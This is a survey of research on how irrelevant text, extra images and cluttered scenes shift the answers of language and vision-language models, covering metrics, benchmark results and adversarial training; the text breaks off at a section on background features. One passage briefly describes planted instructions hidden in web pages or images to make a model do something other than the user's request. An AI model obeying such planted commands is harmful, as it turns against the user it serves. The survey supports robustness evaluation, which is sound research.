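# Robustness of vision and language models to irrelevant or cluttered inputs

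## Irrelevant inputs and what robustness to them means

Language models take text as input, vision-language models take images and text, and both answer in text. A user or a program supplies the input, and often most of it is irrelevant to the question. A distractor is content in an input that does not change the correct answer. A model is robust to distractors when its answers do not depend on them. This robustness matters a good deal for agents, which are systems in which a model reads source files, web pages and tool outputs before each step.

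In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a football question with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The model correctly named Liverpool as the team that came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League. When they added a run of made-up words, such as "grfogdm" and "wzkco", before the same question, the model named Napoli, and its explanation put Liverpool third.

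In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word on it. One photograph shows a clock and a note reading "taxi". When a vision-language model has to choose between "clock" and "taxi", it picks "clock" if the note is blank and "taxi" if the word is there. Over 1,162 such photographs, the effect varied widely among models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points, while that of an eight-billion-parameter LLaVA model fell by 59.

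### The requirement

Write the input as a pair $(r, d)$, where $r$ is the relevant part and $d$ the distractor. The correct answer depends on $r$ alone. If $f$ stands for the model's answer, robustness to distractors means

$$f(r, d) = f(r) \quad \text{for every } d \in \mathcal{D}(r),$$

where $\mathcal{D}(r)$ is the set of everything that someone could add to $r$ without changing the correct answer. The input $r$ by itself is the clean input.

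Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) build their tests on this pattern in *Back to the Question*. Each test item has a multiple-choice question and a set of images, exactly one of which shows the evidence. The clean input is the same question with only that image. The question, the evidence and the correct answer stay fixed, so a systematic fall in accuracy must come from the extra images.

The equation requires the answer to stay the same, not to be correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer to $r$ and $(r, d)$ satisfies it, so a robustness figure means little without the clean accuracy beside it. Models also sample their answers, so the same question can get different answers even without a distractor. A single flip, such as Liverpool to Napoli, is therefore weak evidence by itself that the distractor had an effect. Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times without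 the made-up words and 20 times with them, then subtracted the amount of apparent change that repetition alone would produce. For a model that samples, the requirement is that each answer be as likely given $(r, d)$ as given $r$.

Deciding what belongs in $\mathcal{D}(r)$ requires a judgement about meaning, which is easy to get wrong. If the question is "Where is the wineglass?", a second photograph containing a wineglass is not a distractor, because it supports its own answer. Huynh and colleagues use annotations or another model to screen candidate images and discard those that could support an answer independently.

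### Kinds of distractor

The simplest distractors in text are meaningless tokens, such as the made-up words above. Off-topic statements are coherent but concern another subject, and may come from an unrelated web page, an earlier conversation about something else, or a caption that belongs to a different picture. Hard distractors resemble the evidence needed for the answer. In a well-known example from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph names John Elway. After Jia and Liang add a final sentence that gives a quarterback called Jeff Dean the jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system under test changes its answer to Jeff Dean.

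Irrelevant input usually does more harm when it resembles relevant input. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models (trained to write out intermediate steps before the answer) random documents, unrelated chat histories and hard distractors written for each question. The hard distractors lowered every model's average score the most.

Images offer other places for irrelevant content:

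- The background is part of almost every photograph. It does particular harm when it is a spurious feature, one that went along with the answer in the training data without determining it, as water does behind a seabird.
- Extra objects share the frame with the object in question, and whole extra images can accompany the relevant one.
- Text or marks may sit on an object in the scene, as on the sticky note, or an editor may draw them into the picture afterwards, for example a handwritten formula beside a geometry figure.

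The effect of an added object depends on the target it appears with. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, sort added objects by their relation to the target. A bird cage is "aligned" beside a bird, since the two often occur together, and "conflicting" beside a vehicle. A television is irrelevant to both. In their object-classification test, conflicting objects lowered accuracy the most, and aligned ones did little or no harm. A list of distracting objects is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the target for each object.

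### What falls outside the definition

Image corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, hides evidence and adds no content. A model that fails on a blurred chart may be unable to read it, whereas a model that fails on a sharp chart with a useless annotation had all the information it needed. Models that are more sensitive to such distractors are not necessarily more sensitive to corruption. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without reasoning training on the 506 pictures of their benchmark, Distract-Bench. Under corruption, the reasoning models retained about the same share of their accuracy as the others, but under distractors they retained 5 points less on average.

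Counterfactual context contradicts the answer. Here the right response is no longer obvious, because a user who supplies a document may well want the model to follow it over what the model learned in training. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, set the cases side by side on one query, "The capital of Germany is". They measured how a preceding text changes the model's raw score (its logit) for "Berlin":

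| Text before the query | Kind | Change in score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Evidence | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Related statement | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | Random token | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | Off-topic statement | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | Off-topic statement | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | Counterfactual context | −2.6 |

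This single query does not establish a general ranking. Still, the longer sentence about computers lowered the score of "Berlin" almost as much as the contradiction did, while the sentence about France, which has the form of a hard distractor, raised it because it serves as a worked example of the task. Counterfactual context greatly reduces accuracy on whole test sets. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 79.4% to 22.4%.

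*ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal et al., 2026) considers false claims about images, such as a picture of a doormat that reads "welcome". The claim that the mat reads "departure" is false of this picture but could be true of another mat, while the claim that the mat reduces the weight of anyone who steps on it is false of every mat. Both claims contradict facts, so neither is a distractor in the sense used here. The "taxi" note is a borderline case. It counts as a distractor because writing "taxi" on a piece of paper does not amount to claiming that the clock is a taxi, and the question is about what the picture shows.

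Planted instructions fall outside the definition because they ask for a different task. Someone hides a command in a web page or an image so that the model will carry it out instead of the user's request, and the model fails if it obeys. *QuISE* (2026) makes a similar distinction for text inside images, which models may treat either as evidence about the scene or as an order that replaces the question. Editorial comments, copied conversations and leftover interface text often read like commands too, but nobody means the model to follow them. They count as distractors because the correct output is the same with or without them. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests models on reference material that contains this kind of text.

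### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model is oversensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer has not, and overstable if its answer stays the same when the correct answer has changed. Jia and Liang introduced this contrast to separate their work from earlier research on images. An oversensitive image classifier gives different labels to two photographs that differ only by invisible noise. An overstable reading comprehension model treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as if they meant the same thing.

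Hard distractors involve both oversensitivity and overstability, which can make the terms confusing. The Jeff Dean error is oversensitivity when measured on the whole input, because an irrelevant sentence changed the answer. Its cause is overstability at the sentence level, meaning that the system did not distinguish a statement that answers the question from one that shares words with it. Made-up words don't cause this confusion, because there is no rival statement to mistake for the evidence.

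A model that gives the same answer to every input meets the requirement $f(r, d) = f(r)$. A model that ignores every sentence after the first also meets it, as long as the evidence is in the first sentence. A remedy for distraction therefore also needs to be tested on inputs where the added content does change the correct answer.

### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy with distractors, in percentage points. Dividing accuracy with distractors by clean accuracy gives the share of clean accuracy kept, which Sun and colleagues report as relative robustness. The two are easy to mix up. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy from 77.8% to 48.0%, a drop of 29.8 percentage points, or 38.3% of its clean accuracy.

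The choice of average also affects the reported loss. The same study's largest loss, 80.6% for a small DeepSeek model, was calculated from a harmonic mean of eleven scores. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest score, and one tool-use score had fallen from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary mean of the eleven scores falls by about 45%.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers five questions, first clean and then with each of three distractors:

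| Question | Clean | Distractor 1 | Distractor 2 | Distractor 3 | Change in share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 0 |
| B | right | right | right | wrong | −1/3 |
| C | right | right | wrong | right | −1/3 |
| D | right | right | right | right | 0 |
| E | wrong | right | wrong | right | +2/3 |

Clean accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80%. With distractors, the model is right 12 times out of 15, also 80%. The drop is therefore zero and the share of accuracy kept is 100%, even though the distractors changed some answers. Retention, the share of originally right answers that stay right, is 10 out of 12, or 83%. Instability, which Zhang and colleagues define as the average size of the change per question regardless of its sign, is 27%. They pair it with worst-tail degradation, the average loss among the questions with the largest losses. For GPT-5.5 on a broad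 multiple-choice test, made-up words raised average accuracy by 0.3 points, while accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by 10 points. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) uses a simpler related measure, the flip rate, which is the percentage of items whose answer changes.

Worst-case accuracy is stricter still, counting a question as right only if the model answers it correctly with every distractor tried. Only A and D in the table pass, so worst-case accuracy is 40%. This measure is suitable when someone may choose the distractor, while average-case accuracy is suitable for ordinary clutter. The gap between them can be wide. One system in Jia and Liang's experiments scored 80.0 on clean paragraphs, 46.9 with one randomly chosen hard distractor and 34.2 with the most harmful of up to five.

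Huynh and colleagues are equally strict about the order of the answer options. Their circular accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model answers correctly under every rotation of the options, so a model gets no credit for guessing a favoured letter that happens to be right in one order.

All of these measures register a distractor only when it changes an answer. Whether it does depends on the margin, a continuous quantity that *MoGround* (2026) defines as the score of the correct option minus the highest score among the wrong ones, on the clean input. A distractor flips a correct answer when it shifts the scores by more than the margin. In that study, the margin on the image alone predicted which correct answers an irrelevant caption would overturn.

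### The adversarial training objective

Adversarial training means training on inputs altered to make the current model fail, with the correct answers kept. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work builds on:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

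$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label, with both $x$ and $y$ drawn from the data distribution $P$. The loss $L$ is large when the model is wrong, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes to the image. Mądry and colleagues use norm-bounded perturbations, in which no pixel value may change by more than a small limit $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that most raises the current model's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

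Because pixels are numbers, an attacker can use calculus to choose how to change them. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back within it. The objective also offers a guarantee in principle, since no change in $S$ can fool the model if the loss is small for every change in $S$. In practice the search may miss the true maximum, though Mądry and colleagues found that searches from many random starting points ended at very similar losses.

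For distractors the formula keeps its shape:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(r,y)\sim P} \left[ \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}(r)} L(\theta, (r, d), y) \right].$$

Robustness to distractors differs from robustness to small pixel changes in the set $S$ over which the maximum is taken. A pixel change belongs to $S$ if it is small enough, which a computer can check immediately, and its small size gives us reason to believe that the label still holds. A distractor can be a paragraph or half the picture, so someone has to check that the correct answer stays the same. Sun and colleagues started with 800 image questions and kept 506 after human experts examined every edited picture.

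The search for the worst distractor is also harder, because sentences do not vary continuously and a small step along a gradient does not lead from one valid sentence to another. Researchers instead generate candidate distractors and test them on the model. The highest loss they find is only a lower bound on the true maximum over $\mathcal{D}(r)$, so a low loss on the distractors tried does not guarantee a low loss on the rest.

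Practical methods therefore replace the maximum with something easier to compute. Training on static distractors, which are written before training begins, usually minimises the average loss over a fixed collection. Training on adaptive distractors stays closer to the original formula because it searches for new distractors against the current model. Another option is to train for the requirement $f(r, d) = f(r)$ directly. Huynh and colleagues add a penalty for the difference between the model's answer probabilities with and without the extra images, using its prediction on the clean input as the reference. Because this penalty rewards consistency, it can also reinforce a wrong answer to the clean input.

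## How irrelevant text changes language models' answers

Early tests of distraction in large language models used grade-school maths problems. Each problem has one numerical answer, so researchers can easily add a sentence that leaves the answer unchanged and count the errors. Recent models do well on the simplest of these tests. Newer experiments examine answers to individual questions, which irrelevant text can still change even when average accuracy stays the same.

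### Maths problems with an irrelevant addition

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, to make a test set of thousands of variations called GSM-IC. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is still 24 after a sentence is added about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. They deliberately chose easy problems, each of which at least one of their prompting methods could solve.

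OpenAI's Codex model, prompted with one example worked step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with an added irrelevant sentence. Accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem, compared with 80.7% when it was off-topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem, or contained a number similar in size to those in the problem.

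The model did not always use the irrelevant number. In another problem, Maria needs an $8 bar of soap every two months, which comes to $48 a year. When the problem also included a sentence about the shampoo her neighbour buys every ten months, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96.

Worst-case accuracy was much lower than the average. Shi and colleagues added about 40 different irrelevant sentences to each problem, one at a time, and the model solved only 6% of the problems with every sentence. When they sampled 20 solutions per input and took the majority answer, average accuracy rose to 88.1%, but worst-case accuracy reached only 30%. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information helped less, with average accuracy of 77.8% and worst-case accuracy of 15%.

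Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote additions that seem to call for a calculation. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The test set is called GSM-NoOp because the added clause corresponds to no operation. The drops were large, even for the strongest models of the time:

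| Model | Accuracy without the clause (%) | Accuracy with the clause (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in Llama-3-8B's prompt, each containing a useless clause, and its accuracy stayed the same. In GSM-IC, by contrast, a single worked example with an irrelevant sentence raised Codex's accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%.

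Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and turn statements into operations without understanding them. But some of the added clauses allow another explanation. One question asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items first. A person who expects every condition in a school problem to matter could make the same mistake.

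The figures for the smallest models also need caution. *GSM-Symbolic* gives identical GSM-NoOp scores for the base and instruction-trained versions of several models, such as 8.7% for both versions of Gemma-7b. Its results for problems with changed names and numbers have the same duplication, with 25.6% for both versions of Gemma-7b. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated that part of the work and found 47.7% for the base version and 22.8% for the instruction-trained version. The original table therefore probably lists one version's result for both. The OpenAI models have separate figures.

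### How later models do on these problems

The irrelevant text in GSM-IC has much less effect on later models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models kept high accuracy on the benchmark even when they reasoned at length. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the 100 GSM8K problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used as templates. Irrelevant context had some effect, but performance collapsed only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

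Progress on GSM-NoOp is harder to track because the original test set is not public. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a re-created version and a control set whose neutral clauses have the same length and numbers as the misleading ones. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of a misleading clause from the effect of a longer problem with more numbers. However, scores on a re-created set are not directly comparable with the 2024 scores on the original.

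Models still make errors on other tests. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that controlled distractors in synthetic maths problems affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) shuffled sentences about uninvolved people into word problems and observed that models may overlook a statement they need. Unlike the kiwi error, this mistake can occur without an irrelevant number entering the calculation.

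Irrelevant documents can also interfere with factual recall. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a report on a new base model, compares scores on factual questions asked alone and with documents that do not contain the answer. Adding the documents lowered scores by 30–40%. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

Part of this loss may come from the form of the prompt. Before each test question, the model saw four solved examples, which in the condition with documents came with the documents that supported their answers. A model that followed these examples would look for the answer in the test question's documents, which did not contain it, even if it would have recalled the fact when asked directly.

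### Answer flips that average accuracy hides

In these tests, a distractor counts as harmful if it lowers average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, whose football example opened this report, asked whether individual answers stay the same when average accuracy does. They used made-up words because these contain no facts or instructions relevant to a question. They drew random strings of three to eight letters, removed those too common in English, and joined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. They put each context before the question as a separate message.

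Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 1,690 questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard open-ended questions), and SimpleQA Verified (questions with short factual answers). Six of the models answered without reasoning. Reasoning cannot be switched off in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the researchers used the lowest setting.

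Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly without any added context, and $s_{ij}$ the probability when context $j$ comes first. With $M$ contexts, the average change for that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}.$$

Instability averages the size of this change over all $N$ questions:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

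Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the worst $K$ percent of questions, which is $m$ questions:

$$\mathcal{W}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}.$$

Here $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the largest loss, $\Delta_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. Zhang and colleagues set $K$ to 10.

Suppose irrelevant context lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.5 on one question and raises it from 0.4 to 0.8 on another. Average accuracy stays at 0.65, but instability, the average absolute change, is 0.4. If the test also includes eight questions on which nothing changes, the average change is still zero and instability falls to 0.08. Worst-tail degradation is 0.4, because the worst tenth of the ten questions is the one that got worse.

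Instability can still understate how much an answer depends on the particular made-up words, because it measures only their average effect on each question. If a model is right half the time on a question without added context, always right with five of the contexts, and always wrong with the other five, then $\Delta_i$ is zero.

### Correcting for chance

The probabilities $s_{i0}$ and $s_{ij}$ can't be observed directly, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them from repeated answers, 20 without context and two with each of the ten contexts. Chance alone then produces apparent instability. If a model is right half the time on a question with or without context, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. These differences do not cancel out, because instability ignores their sign. Worst-tail degradation has a similar problem, since some of the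 questions that look worst do so only by chance.

To estimate how much of the measured effect was due to chance, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which context makes no difference. In each one, they drew both the "without context" and the "with context" answers at random from the real answers given without context, then calculated instability and worst-tail degradation. They subtracted the average simulated value of each measure, the noise floor, from the measured value. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this correction roughly halved both measures, reducing instability from 4.6% to 2.4% and worst-tail degradation from 20.6% to 10.0%.

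The subtraction is only approximate. True instability cannot be smaller than the size of the average change, yet gpt-oss-120b on GPQA has a corrected instability of 1.2% and an average change of −2.1 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured worst-tail degradation by using half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. On MMLU-Pro this gave 12.0% for GPT-5.5 and 51.8% for Mistral Large 3, close to the corrected values of 10.0% and 47.3%, so repetition noise does not explain the main result.

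### Results for the eight models

Each cell gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points, then the corrected instability and worst-tail degradation in percent:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HLE | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 / 2.4 / 10.0 | +0.6 / 4.9 / 12.2 | 0.0 / 1.4 / 4.3 | −0.9 / 2.4 / 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 / 4.6 / 26.2 | −0.8 / 6.2 / 21.7 | −1.5 / 3.1 / 18.8 | +0.4 / 2.3 / 7.4 |
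| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 19.7 | −0.9 / 5.6 / 22.7 | −0.2 / 1.0 / 5.4 | −0.7 / 3.1 / 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 / 4.8 / 15.9 | −0.2 / 3.0 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 1.2 / 4.2 | −5.9 / 6.9 / 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 5.4 / 21.4 | +0.6 / 6.6 / 22.7 | −1.1 / 2.5 / 15.6 | −0.4 / 4.7 / 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 / 8.3 / 47.3 | −3.0 / 11.3 / 53.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 / 12.2 | −1.8 / 9.6 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 3.6 / 15.3 | −2.1 / 1.2 / 8.5 | −0.2 / 0.8 / 3.3 | −0.5 / 1.8 / 9.2 |
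| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 / 5.9 / 17.6 | +8.5 / 13.6 / 21.5 | +0.7 / 3.1 / 10.6 | −2.0 / 7.0 / 34.4 |

Irrelevant text never changes GPT-5.5's average accuracy by more than 0.9 points, and most of the other average changes are also close to zero. Accuracy can still change a lot on some questions. GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro did not change at all, but its accuracy fell by almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that declined most together account for 88.3% of the total change.

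Irrelevant text can also affect accuracy differently in models with similar instability. On GPQA, the two least stable models are Mistral Large 3, whose accuracy falls by 3.0 points, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose accuracy rises by 8.5 points. The low values on HLE don't necessarily show robustness. GPT-4.1 answers only 3.8% of those questions correctly without context, so few of its answers could change from right to wrong.

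Zhang and colleagues used another model to classify the errors on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes. One question required calculating 22 / 2 + 9. With the made-up words, GPT-5.4 calculated 11 + 9 as 19 and kept that answer. Without them, it first wrote 19 but then calculated 20 and corrected its choice. On SimpleQA, 96% of the new errors were factual errors, such as naming the wrong runner-up in the football example.

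### Which questions flip

Zhang and colleagues found almost no overlap in which questions were fragile for different models, so developers cannot rely on finding these questions once and checking them in each new system. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00. The researchers also compared the tenth of questions on which each model declined most. On average, 9% of the MMLU-Pro questions on either of two models' lists were on both, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

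Noisy measurements can make a correlation look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing two halves of each model's answers, and found that the changes on MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.73 on average. By their calculation, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. The fragile questions therefore do differ between models.

A question's properties are weak predictors of whether irrelevant text will flip a model's answer. Ambiguous wording was unrelated to the size or direction of the change. Answers tended to change more when the model was already unsure, but the correlation was modest (0.21), and uncertainty did not predict whether the change would help or hurt. A developer could use uncertainty to decide which answers to check more often, but would still miss many flips.

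The type of irrelevant text makes some difference. Besides made-up words, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with random real tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had answered 20 unrelated questions from the same benchmark. All of them caused flips, and the earlier questions and answers caused the highest instability, perhaps because they look most like the task. Made-up words had the worst tail of the four on MMLU-Pro and the mildest on SimpleQA. The different types of text affected partly overlapping sets of questions, with average correlations between types of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

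Even ten tokens of made-up words flipped some answers. For GPT-5.4, worst-tail degradation grew as the context lengthened from 10 to 10,000 tokens, whereas for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Length also affected which questions flipped. GPT-5.4's changes with 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those at 10,000. A test with short distractors is therefore a poor predictor of which questions will fail in a long conversation.

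The training that turns a base model into an assistant can also make its individual answers less stable, even when it improves accuracy. In experiments with smaller open models and contexts of 1,000 tokens, instability rose from 3.7% in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 6.3% in the finished version. For Gemma-4-12B, it rose from 6.7% to 8.4%, and worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5% to 40.7%. Both finished models were more accurate than their base versions.

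Made-up words are a mild test because nobody chose them to mislead models. Zhang and colleagues cite other work in which an automated search finds distractors that sharply reduce accuracy.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning gives a model a chance to notice a mistake, as GPT-5.4 did when it corrected 19 to 20, but it also gives the model more chances to use irrelevant material. Studies have found evidence of both effects. Irrelevant text can also change how much a model reasons.

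Zhang and colleagues varied reasoning effort on MMLU-Pro. Raising GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation, and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Raising effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further for either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no new calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

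Asking GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, to think step by step had a similar effect. Its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7% to 6.4% on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8% to 7.6% on SimpleQA. The smaller improvement on SimpleQA makes sense because writing out the steps of a calculation can expose a mistake, but a question about a single fact has few steps to check.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, left the models to decide how long to reason. They placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before each of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. All five models reasoned for less time and got fewer answers right:

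| Model | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy with Shakespeare (%) | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | −21% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | −32% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | −51% |

The models did not appear to mistake the plays for part of the problem. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning, Rodionov and colleagues found only brief remarks that the text was irrelevant. They also tested two of the models with mathematical lemmas and proofs in place of the plays, which shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy about as much as the plays had.

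Irrelevant text shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning, mostly by reducing how much it checked its answers. On a set of easier maths problems, the model reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens on clean inputs and 698 with irrelevant text, a reduction of 12%. The reasoning after that answer shrank by 36%.

A further experiment separated the effect of the irrelevant text from that of the reasoning already written. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly complete reasoning, deleted its last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with varying amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model finished reasoning within those tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a check, became rarer. The model also reported more confidence in identical partial solutions when irrelevant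 text was present.

Shorter reasoning does not explain the whole loss. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays still in the prompt and to 69.3% with the plays removed, both well below the 74.5% on clean inputs. The researchers also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on problems with irrelevant text until it reasoned for almost its normal length. It still scored 93.8% with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, compared with 96.1% without it. Irrelevant text seems to make models' checks of their own work less effective as well as less frequent.

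Gema and colleagues found cases in which longer reasoning made models less accurate. They asked trivial questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. They inserted one to five distractors between the description and the question, either numerical statements, such as probabilities, or Python code. With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less with numerical distractors, and with code it rose as the reasoning budget grew. In the transcripts, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy declines as reasoning gets longer when distractors are present.

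Part of this evidence shows only a correlation. In one set-up, Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five numerical distractors fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because a model may write more after it has already gone wrong. In the other set-up, the researchers asked for a particular reasoning budget, which gives better evidence of cause. R1's sharp decline disappeared there, but Claude Opus 4's remained. Every counting question included distractors, so the tests cannot show how much accuracy Claude would have lost without them.

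Differences in design can account for much of the apparent disagreement. A model can't calculate with made-up words, so extra reasoning mainly helps it solve the question and correct slips. Numbers and code can prompt it to do irrelevant calculations. Task difficulty also matters. Reasoning improves GPT-5.4's clean accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 81.2% without reasoning to 89.5% at high effort. On the fruit question, the model is already right, so further reasoning can't improve the answer but could make it wrong.

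The findings of Rodionov and colleagues are compatible with both of the others because they concern how much a model reasons. A shorter reasoning trace is harmless or even useful on an easy question but lowers accuracy on a hard one. In repeated runs on 30 of their olympiad problems, most of the accuracy loss occurred on problems of medium and high difficulty. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, made-up words shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on MMLU-Pro by 20% at high effort, but its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.4 reasoned slightly longer with the made-up words, so they do not shorten every model's reasoning.

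Irrelevant text lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on GPQA by very different amounts in the two studies. With 10,000 tokens of made-up words and the lowest reasoning effort, accuracy fell 2.1 points from a clean baseline of 63.4%. With 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare and the highest effort, it fell 20.7 points from 78.3%, and the model's reasoning became two thirds shorter. The prompts and the irrelevant text also differed, so effort alone may not explain the gap. But a model that gains accuracy from long reasoning can lose more accuracy when irrelevant text shortens that reasoning.

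## How backgrounds, extra objects and added details mislead vision models

Image classifiers, which give each image one label from a fixed list, learn to rely on a photograph's background when it helps them predict the label during training. Models that find objects or answer questions about images also make errors when someone adds an object to a scene or a true but irrelevant detail to a diagram.

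### How a classifier learns to use the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds, a set of images in which birds cut out of photographs are pasted onto pictures of water or forest. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature because it alone determines the label, and the background is a spurious feature.

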